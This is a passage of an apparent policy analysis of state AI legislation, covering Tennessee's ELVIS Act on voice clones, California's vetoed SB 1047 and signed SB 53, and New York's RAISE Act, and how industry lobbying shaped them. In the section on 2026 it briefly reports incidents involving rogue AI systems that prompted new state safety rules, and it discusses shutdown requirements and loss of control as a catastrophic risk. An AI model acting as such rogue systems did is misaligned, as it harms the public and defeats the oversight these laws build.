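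Only the rule on advertising and fundraising resembles the 1984 act. Someone who uploaded a fake Drake song without using it to sell anything would probably not have been liable under that act, but could now be sued under the rule on publishing.

The scope of the rule on tools is less clear. A program built and sold to imitate one singer seems an obvious target, but a general audio generator has many uses. *The King Is Back in the Digital Era*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, treats the status of general tools as an open question. A developer of general-purpose models would therefore have a reasonable defense, which may be one reason the largest AI companies did not oppose the law more strongly.

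A record label can sue on a singer's behalf if it has an exclusive recording contract with the singer or an exclusive license to distribute the singer's recordings. The singer can also sue, but many singers could not afford to, while a label has lawyers and can pursue cases for its whole roster. Film studios got no equivalent right for their actors. The publishing rule depends on whether the individual authorized the use, so on a plain reading a label could not sue over a clone that its singer had approved.

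The act also benefits estates. The right lasts for ten years after a person's death, and after that it ends if the heirs stop using it commercially for two years. Because the act now counts the commercial availability of a recording as use, an estate can keep the right more or less indefinitely by leaving the star's records on sale.

The 1984 law also made some violations a misdemeanor, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) notes that this criminal liability now extends to voice replicas.

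### Who objected, and what changed

Film studios worried about how the bill would affect movies based on real people. Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, said it "would absolutely chill the exercise of First Amendment-protected speech" (Al-Sibai, *Experts Slam Tennessee's New Law Banning AI Impersonations*). TechNet, the technology trade group that later opposed SB 53, told the House subcommittee that the bill's wording was too broad.

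NetChoice, another technology trade group, made its case less carefully. Its *The Tennessee Legislature Could Make Posting Your Concert Pictures Illegal* warned that people who brightened a photo would have to attach a disclaimer, and that someone who shared a clip of a friend's stand-up routine could be sued if the friend's joke resembled a famous comedian's. The bill did not require disclaimers or protect jokes. The warning about concert pictures was better founded, because the publishing rule covers likenesses and has no exception for ordinary users.

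Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, made this point more convincingly in *Will Tennessee's New AI Voice Law Have Unintended Consequences* (2024). The law's definition of voice seems to cover the lead singer of an Elvis tribute band. The law might also cover somebody who sends a friend a photo of Elvis, knowing that the estate dislikes it. The photo example is a bit of a stretch, because the rule requires making the likeness available "to the public", but the tribute band example looks right to me.

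At the February 13 hearing, the RIAA's witness, Jessie Richard, accused opponents who wanted "categorical exemptions" of defending their own economic interests in speech that the First Amendment does not protect, according to NSAI's *Landmark ELVIS Act Builds Momentum* (2024). The subcommittee approved the bill that day. The full House Commerce Committee approved it on February 27 and recommended an amendment, which the House adopted on March 4. The table compares the final act with the version that Lamberth filed, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 2091* (2024).

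| Provision | Bill as filed | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of voice | Includes simulations | Same |
| Publishing a voice or likeness | Liable if the publisher knows it is unauthorized | Same |
| Tools | Primary purpose is to produce "an individual's" photograph, voice or likeness without authorization | Must concern a "particular, identifiable" individual, and the supplier must know that it is unauthorized |
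| Labels suing for artists | Allowed | Same |
| Exemptions | News, public affairs and sports | Also comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, portrayals in film and television, fleeting uses, and advertisements for exempt works |

The film exemption allows an audiovisual work to portray a real person, unless its makers intend to pass it off as an authentic recording and succeed. This is close to what the studios needed. Rothman says the exemption appears directed at movies and television shows about real people. I have seen no record of who proposed the wording, but its timing and content suggest that legislators were responding to the studios. The narrower rule on tools similarly addresses technology companies' fear of liability for whatever their users make.

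The music industry gave up little in exchange. The provisions on voice, publishing and labels stayed the same, word for word. Even the new exemptions apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", which fits the position Richard had defended. Rothman objected that this condition means the exemptions essentially don't exist until a court rules that a particular use is protected speech. A tribute band probably can't afford to litigate that question, though a studio can.

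### Who bore the cost

The ELVIS Act comes close to what Wilson called client politics, in which a small group gains and those who bear the burden are too scattered to resist. The companies most exposed made voice-cloning tools, and few if any of them mattered to Tennessee's economy. The film industry is centered in California, and its main complaint was addressed. Amazon, a TechNet member, has a large office in Nashville, but a rule on voice cloning hardly affects the work done there.

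Some people in Nashville stood to lose from the law, including tribute singers and impersonators. *ELVIS Act Needs to Be 'Returned to Sender'* (2024), an opinion piece in RealClearPolicy, put the number of Elvis impersonators in the United States at more than 35,000. They are a good example of Olson's latent group, because each faces only a small chance of a lawsuit, which is not worth hiring a lobbyist over. Legislators had also said they did not intend the bill to cover such acts.

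The local technology industry was not united against the bill either. Nashville Scene quoted Tim Estes, the founder of an AI company and co-founder of a Nashville innovation studio, who called existing commercial safeguards on AI "woefully inadequate". Labels and performers often fight over contracts, but they had no reason to fight over this act because it let both sue.

Business power of the kind Lindblom described therefore worked in favor of regulation. Lee could point to 61,617 jobs the bill would protect, and its opponents could not point to a comparable number of Tennessee jobs it would put at risk.

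Another possible explanation is that nearly everybody dislikes having their voice faked. The act protects every individual, and Rodgers thinks it would cover someone whose co-worker circulated a fake recording around the office. Laws against deepfakes are also the most common kind of state AI law, including in states without a music industry. Tennessee might well have passed some protection for voices without the industry's influence. That influence is clearer in how early the state acted and in details such as the labels' right to sue, which ordinary voters were unlikely to demand.

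### Lawsuits and imitators

Private plaintiffs have begun to use the act, but one prominent case does not involve AI. Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola in Nashville in November 2025 over a football advertisement. Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025) reports that the estate alleges an advertising agency hired a Cash tribute singer to sound as much like him as possible. Hypebot reports that the estate is asking for an injunction. Bette Midler brought a similar suit against Ford in the 1980s over a soundalike in its commercials and won a ruling under California law.

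A more relevant case began on November 6, 2026, when Elvis Presley Enterprises sued Suno, a company whose AI generates songs. Vermeer (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* that the plaintiffs say songs reproducing Presley's voice violate Tennessee law. They filed in a California court and added copyright claims, according to Henderson (2026) in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*. Suno makes songs of every kind, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show that its primary purpose is to imitate Presley. The rule against publishing an unauthorized voice looks easier to use, if they can prove Suno knew the voice was unauthorized.

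Other states have followed Tennessee in legislating on voice cloning, though without closely copying its wording. Fowler and Fowler (2025), one of whom is a lawyer for SAG-AFTRA, report that legislators have since proposed similar laws and that bills in Congress include many of the act's main provisions. California and Illinois passed their own laws on digital replicas later in 2024. It is hard to say how much of this Tennessee caused, because the same fake songs alarmed musicians everywhere and the RIAA was calling on other states to act. According to Axios, Tennessee Senator Marsha Blackburn fought a federal ban on state AI laws partly to protect the act.

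### Did Tennessee go on to regulate other AI risks?

Tennessee has also passed laws on AI harms outside music. In 2025 it criminalized AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Ungovr, a website that catalogs AI laws. According to Recording Law, a legal information site, the state also made nonconsensual intimate deepfakes a felony that year, and a law requiring disclosure of election deepfakes took effect on July 1, 2026.

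These laws protect people whom no large Tennessee industry represents, so local industry interest can't fully explain the state's AI policy. But they were politically easy. NetChoice had itself recommended bills on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material as alternatives to the ELVIS Act. Like the ELVIS Act, the laws also target convincing fakes of real people, a wrong that voters can understand without knowing how AI models work.

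Johnson's account of how legislators should learn about AI suggests one reason Tennessee has not passed a catastrophic-risk law. At the 2025 symposium, Johnson said that states should act on the "economic drivers" in their communities, and that private companies would be the first to identify the risks. "We need to be listening to them when they come to us," Johnson said. This approach worked well for singers, because the labels and performers knew about voice cloning early and wanted it stopped. But the companies that know most about a risk such as AI help with biological weapons are based outside Tennessee and would have to pay for the precautions, so the approach works badly there.

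Tennessee now has a direct stake in one frontier developer. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, opened a huge data center in Memphis in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines. Residents and civil rights groups objected to the air pollution, which a catastrophic-risk law would not have addressed, but in July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. Tennessee could lose tax revenue from the data center if it antagonizes xAI, although a data center employs far fewer people than a headquarters.

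## Why did California veto one AI safety bill and sign another a year later?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 on the same date a year later. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both bills. SB 53 required much less of AI companies, and legislators cut it further in the two weeks before they passed it. Many of those cuts match the companies' objections. But Newsom could have pleased most of the companies by vetoing SB 53 too, so lobbying can't be the whole explanation.

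### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have had to write safety protocols, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely before training it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bill would have banned the release of any model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

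An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

The shutdown requirement drew some of the strongest objections. Several developers publish their models' weights, and they cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener limited the requirement to models that a company directly controls, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) noted. Companies that publish weights still had reason to worry about liability, because they would have remained responsible for lightly modified copies. CSIS compared newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan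 and New York, and none of them includes a shutdown requirement.

The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, those maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an order to stop.

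### Who supported and opposed SB 1047

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In all, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom. OpenAI argued that the bill could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that it covered companies doing business in California wherever they were headquartered. That is a good answer to the threat of relocation, but after the veto CalChamber (2024) still thanked Newsom and said the bill would have put California's place as "the global hub of innovation" at tremendous risk.

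Three advocacy groups sponsored the vetoed bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, also backed it, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted the state to hold AI developers responsible for disasters without prescribing their precautions in detail. In August Wiener accepted some of its requests. He replaced a proposed regulatory division with the smaller board, removed criminal penalties and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that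 the company was not certain of this.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, posted that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. The AI industry was therefore divided, although most of its money and nearly all of its trade associations were against the bill.

Hollywood joined the campaign for SB 1047 late. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, supported the bill, and in September more than 100 entertainers, including Mark Hamill and Jane Fonda, urged Newsom in an open letter to sign it. They presented the bill as protection for everyone, not just artists. SB 1047 did not protect actors' voices or likenesses, so the union's support went beyond its members' usual interest in AI.

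### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, and that it lacked an empirical basis. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

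Wiener said the veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. His objection was fair, because covering small models as well would have burdened many more companies. He also said he would have welcomed this input from the governor's office while he could still change the bill.

Two of the objections apply equally well to SB 53, the law Newsom later signed, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also ignores where a company deploys its model. Newsom also wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology, but SB 1047's board could have changed the definition of a covered model by regulation, whereas under SB 53 a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Unless Newsom changed his mind during the year, these objections can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. His demand for evidence is more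 consistent with both decisions, since he commissioned an expert report after the veto and then signed a bill that drew on it.

### The Hollywood bills that Newsom signed

On September 17, 2024, twelve days before the veto, Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas of performers at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles.

AB 2602 covers contract clauses that let an employer use a digital replica of a living performer for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. Under AB 1836, anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead performer in a film, show or recording without the rights holders' consent owes them at least $10,000.

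SAG-AFTRA wanted both of these bills and SB 1047, and got only the two that dealt with its members' work. The three decisions are consistent with the idea that California's politicians regulate AI when a local industry asks for it and refuse when a local industry objects, but they don't prove it, because the bills differed in several other ways.

The likeness bills cost little. SAG-AFTRA's contract with the major studios, which ended the 2023 actors' strike, already required a reasonably specific description before a studio could use a digital replica. AB 2602 mostly extended that protection to performers without a union deal. The bills also built on existing law, since California had protected dead celebrities' likenesses since the 1980s. SB 1047 would have created a new state body, exposed companies to penalties in the hundreds of millions and regulated something no state had regulated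 before. A governor who ignored lobbyists but preferred inexpensive bills that extend existing law would have made the same three choices.

A low-cost bill on frontier models would be a better test, and SB 53 comes close. Newsom signed it even though Hollywood had not campaigned for it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists nearly 50 supporters, including the state's federation of labor unions, but neither SAG-AFTRA nor any film company. It lists only eight opponents, all business groups. This suggests that SB 1047's cost mattered more than its subject, although Newsom may have had other reasons to sign SB 53.

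### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly criticized SB 1047 before the veto. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach that combined company disclosures with incident reports, whistleblower protections and outside assessments.

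In the spring of 2025, Wiener's new bill contained only two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047: a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May. On July 8, after the working group reported, Wiener added the duties on developers.

The Assembly's privacy committee then strengthened the bill in July with amendments that included outside audits from 2030, a rule that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers. The bill went next to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which deliberates in private over hundreds of bills at once. The committee released it on August 29, and the next version no longer required audits, according to the bill texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A second rewrite on September 5 changed dozens of lines.

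| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, summer 2025 | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test for the full duties, besides 10^26 operations | $100 million training cost | $100 million yearly revenue | $500 million yearly revenue |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut the model down | Must disclose whether it can | No rule |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned | Must explain the decision | Must publish a summary of risk assessments |
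| Outside audit | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Risks from internal use | Covered by the safety duties | Must publish assessments | Must send the state confidential summaries |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | All employees, and contractors | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10 to 30 percent of computing cost | $10 million | $1 million |

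Some of the cuts are easy to miss because they are in the definitions. In July, catastrophic harms included those from a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers only cyberattacks that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If a model helped human hackers cause $2 billion in damage, that harm would no longer count. The July text also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the signed one counts only harm from a single incident, which could exclude a long campaign of smaller attacks.

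The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had complained that the definition was too broad and vague. If Culpepper is right that business does best on questions the public doesn't follow, we should expect changes like these. Newspapers can easily report that a state cut a fine by 90 percent, but few readers will notice that the word "assist" was removed.

Some changes made the bill stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 to 50 deaths or serious injuries after the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener why it was so high. The signed law also requires large developers to "comply with" their published frameworks, a phrase missing from the July text. But without audits, the state has no independent check on whether they do.

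The whistleblower cuts drew the most criticism from the bill's own supporters. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Contrary to the Public Press's conclusion, SB 53 does give some protection before harm occurs. The signed text protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The more serious weakness is that most people who might notice such a danger aren't covered employees.

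### What happens if someone steals a model?

Suppose hackers copy a frontier model's weights and the developer discovers this on March 10. In October, someone uses the stolen model in an attack that injures a dozen people. The developer learns on November 1 that the attack involved its model.

Under the July text, any unauthorized access to the weights was a critical safety incident, so the developer would have had to report the theft to the attorney general by March 25. Under the signed law, theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the developer has no duty to report anything in March. Its 15 days start when it discovers the critical safety incident. On the most natural reading, that is November 1, so the report is due on November 16, almost eight months later. If the developer never connects the attack to the stolen model, it may never have to report the theft.

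The 24-hour rule doesn't solve this, because it covers only critical safety incidents. A theft doesn't count as one unless somebody gets hurt or the financial harm is catastrophic. If the thieves used the model to steal $900 million and injured nobody, the developer would have no duty to report the model's theft.

The delay matters because thieves who have a model's weights can retrain it. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model probably keeps some of its safeguards at first, but that thieves with full control "can train those away". An early report would give authorities time to look for the thieves or warn likely targets.

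Companies had a reasonable complaint about the July wording, because "unauthorized access" could include an engineer opening a file without permission, which doesn't need to be reported to the state. But legislators could have fixed this by covering only the copying of weights outside the company, or only incidents that increase the risk of serious harm. New York's legislature had taken the second approach before it agreed to replace much of its bill with SB 53's wording. Reporting would also not have brought much publicity, since the July text already exempted the reports from public records requests.

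A company can still promise in its safety framework to tell the authorities if its model weights are stolen. The law then requires it to keep that promise, so whether the state learns of a theft early depends largely on what each company chooses to put in its framework.

### What the companies spent

Organizations that hire lobbyists in California must report their spending to the secretary of state every quarter. The figures below come from those filings, as analyzed in CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). They exclude campaign contributions, on which Meta spent far more.

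| Company | Lobbying, 2024 | Lobbying, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $10 million | over $3.5 million |
| Meta | – | at least $4.6 million |
| OpenAI | nearly $140,000 | over $155,000 |
| Anthropic | none reported | over $200,000 |

Google spent more on lobbying in California in 2024 than in the previous 20 years combined, according to CalMatters (2025). Most of the 2024 spending came between July and September, when the legislature was voting on SB 1047 and Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. However, Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) notes that Google was also fighting AB 886, a bill that would have made technology platforms pay news publishers. California does not require companies to report how much they spend on each bill, so nobody outside Google can tell how much went to each.

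The 2025 totals have the same problem. Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, described the defeat of rules on data centers' energy use as one of the industry's biggest wins that year. Some money is also counted twice, because Google paid $7 million of its 2024 total to a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which reported the money again when it spent it.

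CalMatters calculated that corporate lobbying succeeded about 60 percent of the time in the 2023–2024 session, while two large unions got their way on nearly 70 percent of bills. But it counted opposition as successful only if a bill failed in the legislature. SB 1047 passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it, so the industry's most important AI victory would count as a defeat under this method.

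Lobbying spending is also a poor guide to who helped write SB 53. Anthropic spent about a twentieth as much as Meta on lobbying in 2025, but Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said that Anthropic gave technical assistance on the bill. Anthropic was also the only major developer to endorse it publicly. Legislators need expertise on frontier models, and few people outside the companies have it.

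### Why Newsom signed SB 53

Wiener called SB 53 "very light touch". At a hearing on September 11, 2025, he argued that safety and innovation were compatible, and that a disaster with no law in place would lead to a much harsher reaction. He also said the bill implemented the working group's report. Mebust said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

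Wiener has said much less about the individual cuts. Soon after the vote, he told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall many of the details, and his office declined to say who had asked for the cuts. The newspaper also requested the legislature's records, but officials withheld any communications with Wiener's office under an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence (San Francisco Public Press, 2026). In November, asked whether the law protected employees who report a danger before it causes harm, Wiener said, "I think it would be before or after." He is probably right about catastrophic dangers, but he sounded unsure.

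Even without those records, the evidence of industry pressure is fairly strong. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said that companies pressed Wiener's team with concerns that whistleblowers might reveal trade secrets. The final text then gave whistleblower protections to fewer people. OpenAI asked Newsom in writing to treat companies that follow federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The signed law partly meets this request by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules, but not international ones, for incident reporting.

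The Chamber of Progress also objected to requiring transparency reports and to counting loss of control as a catastrophic risk, but both provisions stayed in the law. The Software & Information Industry Association still called the bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome", according to Fitzgerald's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*. Eight business groups remained opposed a few days before the final votes of 57–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate.

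Another explanation is that SB 53 was a better bill. Woodside defends its transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy", which helps the state identify harms before deciding how to prevent them. This answers one of Newsom's complaints about SB 1047, and the July text followed the working group's report closely. The group also recommended outside assessments and protection for contractors, but the signed law requires neither. Good design may have made SB 53 easier to sign than SB 1047, but it doesn't explain the cuts made between July and September.

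Newsom's national ambitions may also have mattered, since many people expected him to run for president in 2028. He described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and in January 2026 he called it "a template for the nation". As a candidate, he could claim credit for the country's first frontier AI law without turning most of Silicon Valley against him. But this explanation is hard to test, because if he had vetoed SB 53 too, observers could have said that he was courting technology donors.

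Newsom's ambitions help explain why he signed a law at all, which industry pressure does not. Most likely, he wanted a frontier AI law, the working group gave him a model that large companies could tolerate, and the companies then negotiated away some of the provisions they disliked most. How much each factor contributed is guesswork as long as the legislature keeps its correspondence secret.

### What changed in 2026

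Newsom moved back toward SB 1047 in his last months in office. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), in September 2026, amid alarm over incidents involving rogue AI systems, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. On November 18, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Mandatory standards would go well beyond SB 53, which lets each company set its own.

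In early December, Newsom was planning another order that would let agencies speed up work on new AI rules, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). Wilson's theory can explain this shift better than Stigler's because highly visible incidents had made the public more afraid of AI companies' products, even though the companies had more money at stake in Sacramento than ever. The shift also fits the account based on ambition, since public fear makes strict rules more attractive to a candidate.

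Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former state attorney general, beat the Republican Steve Hilton in the November 2026 election for governor. CBS News (2026) described the race as being about living costs, housing, energy and relations with the federal government. In September, neither candidate would commit to firm policies on AI safety, including two requirements Newsom had just called for, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so Becerra will decide whether to sign any bill that would make those requirements law.

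## Did finance or technology firms shape New York's RAISE Act?

Technology companies and their investors did far more than financial firms to shape New York's law on frontier AI. In June 2025 the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was stricter than California's SB 53. Six months later Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on replacing most of it with SB 53's wording, as technology groups had urged. No bank or insurer appears in the main accounts of that fight, although the state's financial regulator now oversees the developers.

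Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. Bores had worked at the data company Palantir and then at startups, one of which used AI to help banks fight money laundering. *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, from the AI news site Transformer, reports that Bores said companies had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and then failed to live up to them. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared powerful AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags.

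### Did the legislature pass an audit requirement?

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York "initially passed" an audit requirement and that negotiators later removed it. But the bill texts show that the requirement was dropped before the bill passed.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish the auditor's report. The version that both chambers passed on June 12, published under the same title, does not require audits. Neither does the final law, which only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators.

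Legislators also removed a section that spring protecting whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. In March, the maximum fine was 5 percent of everything a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and 15 percent for a repeat violation. A developer that had spent $1 billion could have owed $50 million for a first violation. The June version capped the fine for a first violation at $10 million.

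The sponsors therefore gave up some of their strongest provisions well before Hochul got involved. Bores had sent drafts to the leading AI companies in 2024 and said that some commented in detail, while venture capital groups in California declined to. It is unclear who wanted the audit removed.

### How a governor can rewrite a bill that has already passed

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes a second bill changing it. The second bill is called a chapter amendment. According to Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), from a group that campaigns for open government, it can make small technical corrections or change a bill's basic intent. For the RAISE Act, the procedure went like this:

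1. **Passage.** Both chambers passed the bill on June 12, 2025, and the legislature adjourned five days later.
2. **Waiting.** A governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, but the clock starts only on delivery. Governors can call for bills when they are ready for them. Hochul received this one in December, about 180 days after it passed.
3. **The redline.** On December 9 Hochul sent the sponsors a marked-up text with the changes she wanted.
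4. **Bargaining.** The sponsors and the leaders of both chambers could accept the changes, negotiate or refuse and risk a veto.
5. **Signature.** They reached a deal, and Hochul signed the June version on December 19 with a memo describing the agreed changes in general terms.
6. **The second bill.** Gounardes and Bores introduced the chapter amendment on January 8, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

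The procedure gives lobbyists a second chance after they lose in the legislature. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that the trade group NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, failed to stop the bill there. They then had six months to lobby one person, Governor Hochul. David Carlucci, a former state senator, tells businesses and advocacy groups that a bill's passage is often the beginning of a different process.

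The public can follow very little of this. Reinvent Albany explains that the text of a chapter amendment becomes available only when legislators introduce it, and that the governor's memo sometimes omits specifics. New Yorkers had to wait until January to see exactly what their legislators had agreed to in December.

The governor also has the better bargaining position. Kinniburgh (2025) points out that legislators in Albany do not override vetoes, even of bills that passed unanimously, so the sponsors could expect to get nothing if they rejected the redline. But Hochul had reasons to avoid a veto. City & State's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021) notes that amendments let governors avoid vetoes that would antagonize the legislature. Hochul also wanted to present herself as a leader on AI safety, which would have been hard after vetoing the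 state's main AI safety bill.

Changing a bill at this stage is common in New York, so the change alone does not show that lobbyists were responsible. Kinniburgh counts 228 bills that Hochul vetoed or amended in 2025, or 27 percent. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs some, vetoes nearly 50 bills amid year-end push* (2025) reports that she called for nearly 100 bills in one week that December and vetoed 48 of them. The size of the change to the RAISE Act still needs explaining.

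The June version was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that she signed its replacement eight days later, so the stricter June version appears to have been in force for about a week.

### What the deal changed

Hochul's redline crossed out the entire bill and replaced it with SB 53, nearly word for word, according to two people who had seen the document and spoke to Lapowsky for *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. One of them summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." The sponsors still won some changes over the next ten days. The table compares the June version, SB 53 and the final law (New York State Senate, 2026), which repealed and replaced the June version.

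| Provision | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, final | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million yearly revenue | Over $500 million yearly revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
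| Theft of a model's weights | Must report if it shows an increased risk | Must report only if it causes death or injury | Must report only if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | No | No | Yes, for some employees |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
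| Start date | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

The final New York and California laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. New York's law is weaker on one point, because employees with concerns have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

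Changing the test from computing costs to revenue exempts companies that have raised a lot of money but sell little. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to be training large models without earning revenue. The harm a model can do depends on its capabilities, and a company with no revenue can train a model as capable as a high-revenue company's.

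The deal also removed a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The June version counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. One of Lapowsky's sources said that dropping this clause "just let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models this way. That looks overstated, because even the June version imposed duties only on companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a cheap distilled model alone would not have brought DeepSeek under the law.

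### How much was the 72-hour deadline worth?

The sponsors presented the 72-hour deadline as one of their main victories. In City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they contrasted it with the 15 days in Hochul's proposal. The definition of an incident matters much more than the deadline.

In the earlier example of the stolen model, the developer discovers the theft on March 10 and learns on November 1 that somebody has used the model in an attack that injured people. Under the June version of the RAISE Act, the company would have had to report by March 13 if the theft was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, the 72 hours start on November 1, so the report is due on November 4. Under SB 53, it is due on November 16. The sponsors won the shorter deadline, so New York gets the report 12 days sooner than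 California would, but they gave way on the definition, which delays the report by nearly eight months compared with the June version.

Gounardes's office said he wrote the June provision specifically to close this loophole in California's law. He told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors "could not get them to see our point of view" on adopting California's approach and would try to fix it later.

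Other concessions to the sponsors may turn out to matter more. New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, whereas Hochul's proposal required only a description of how it approaches them. This gives the attorney general slightly stronger grounds to challenge a vague framework. The new office can also write regulations, including new reporting requirements, without further legislation, a general power that SB 53 did not give California's agencies. The office could plausibly use this power to ask for more information about thefts, though a company might argue in court that this went beyond the statute's definition of an incident.

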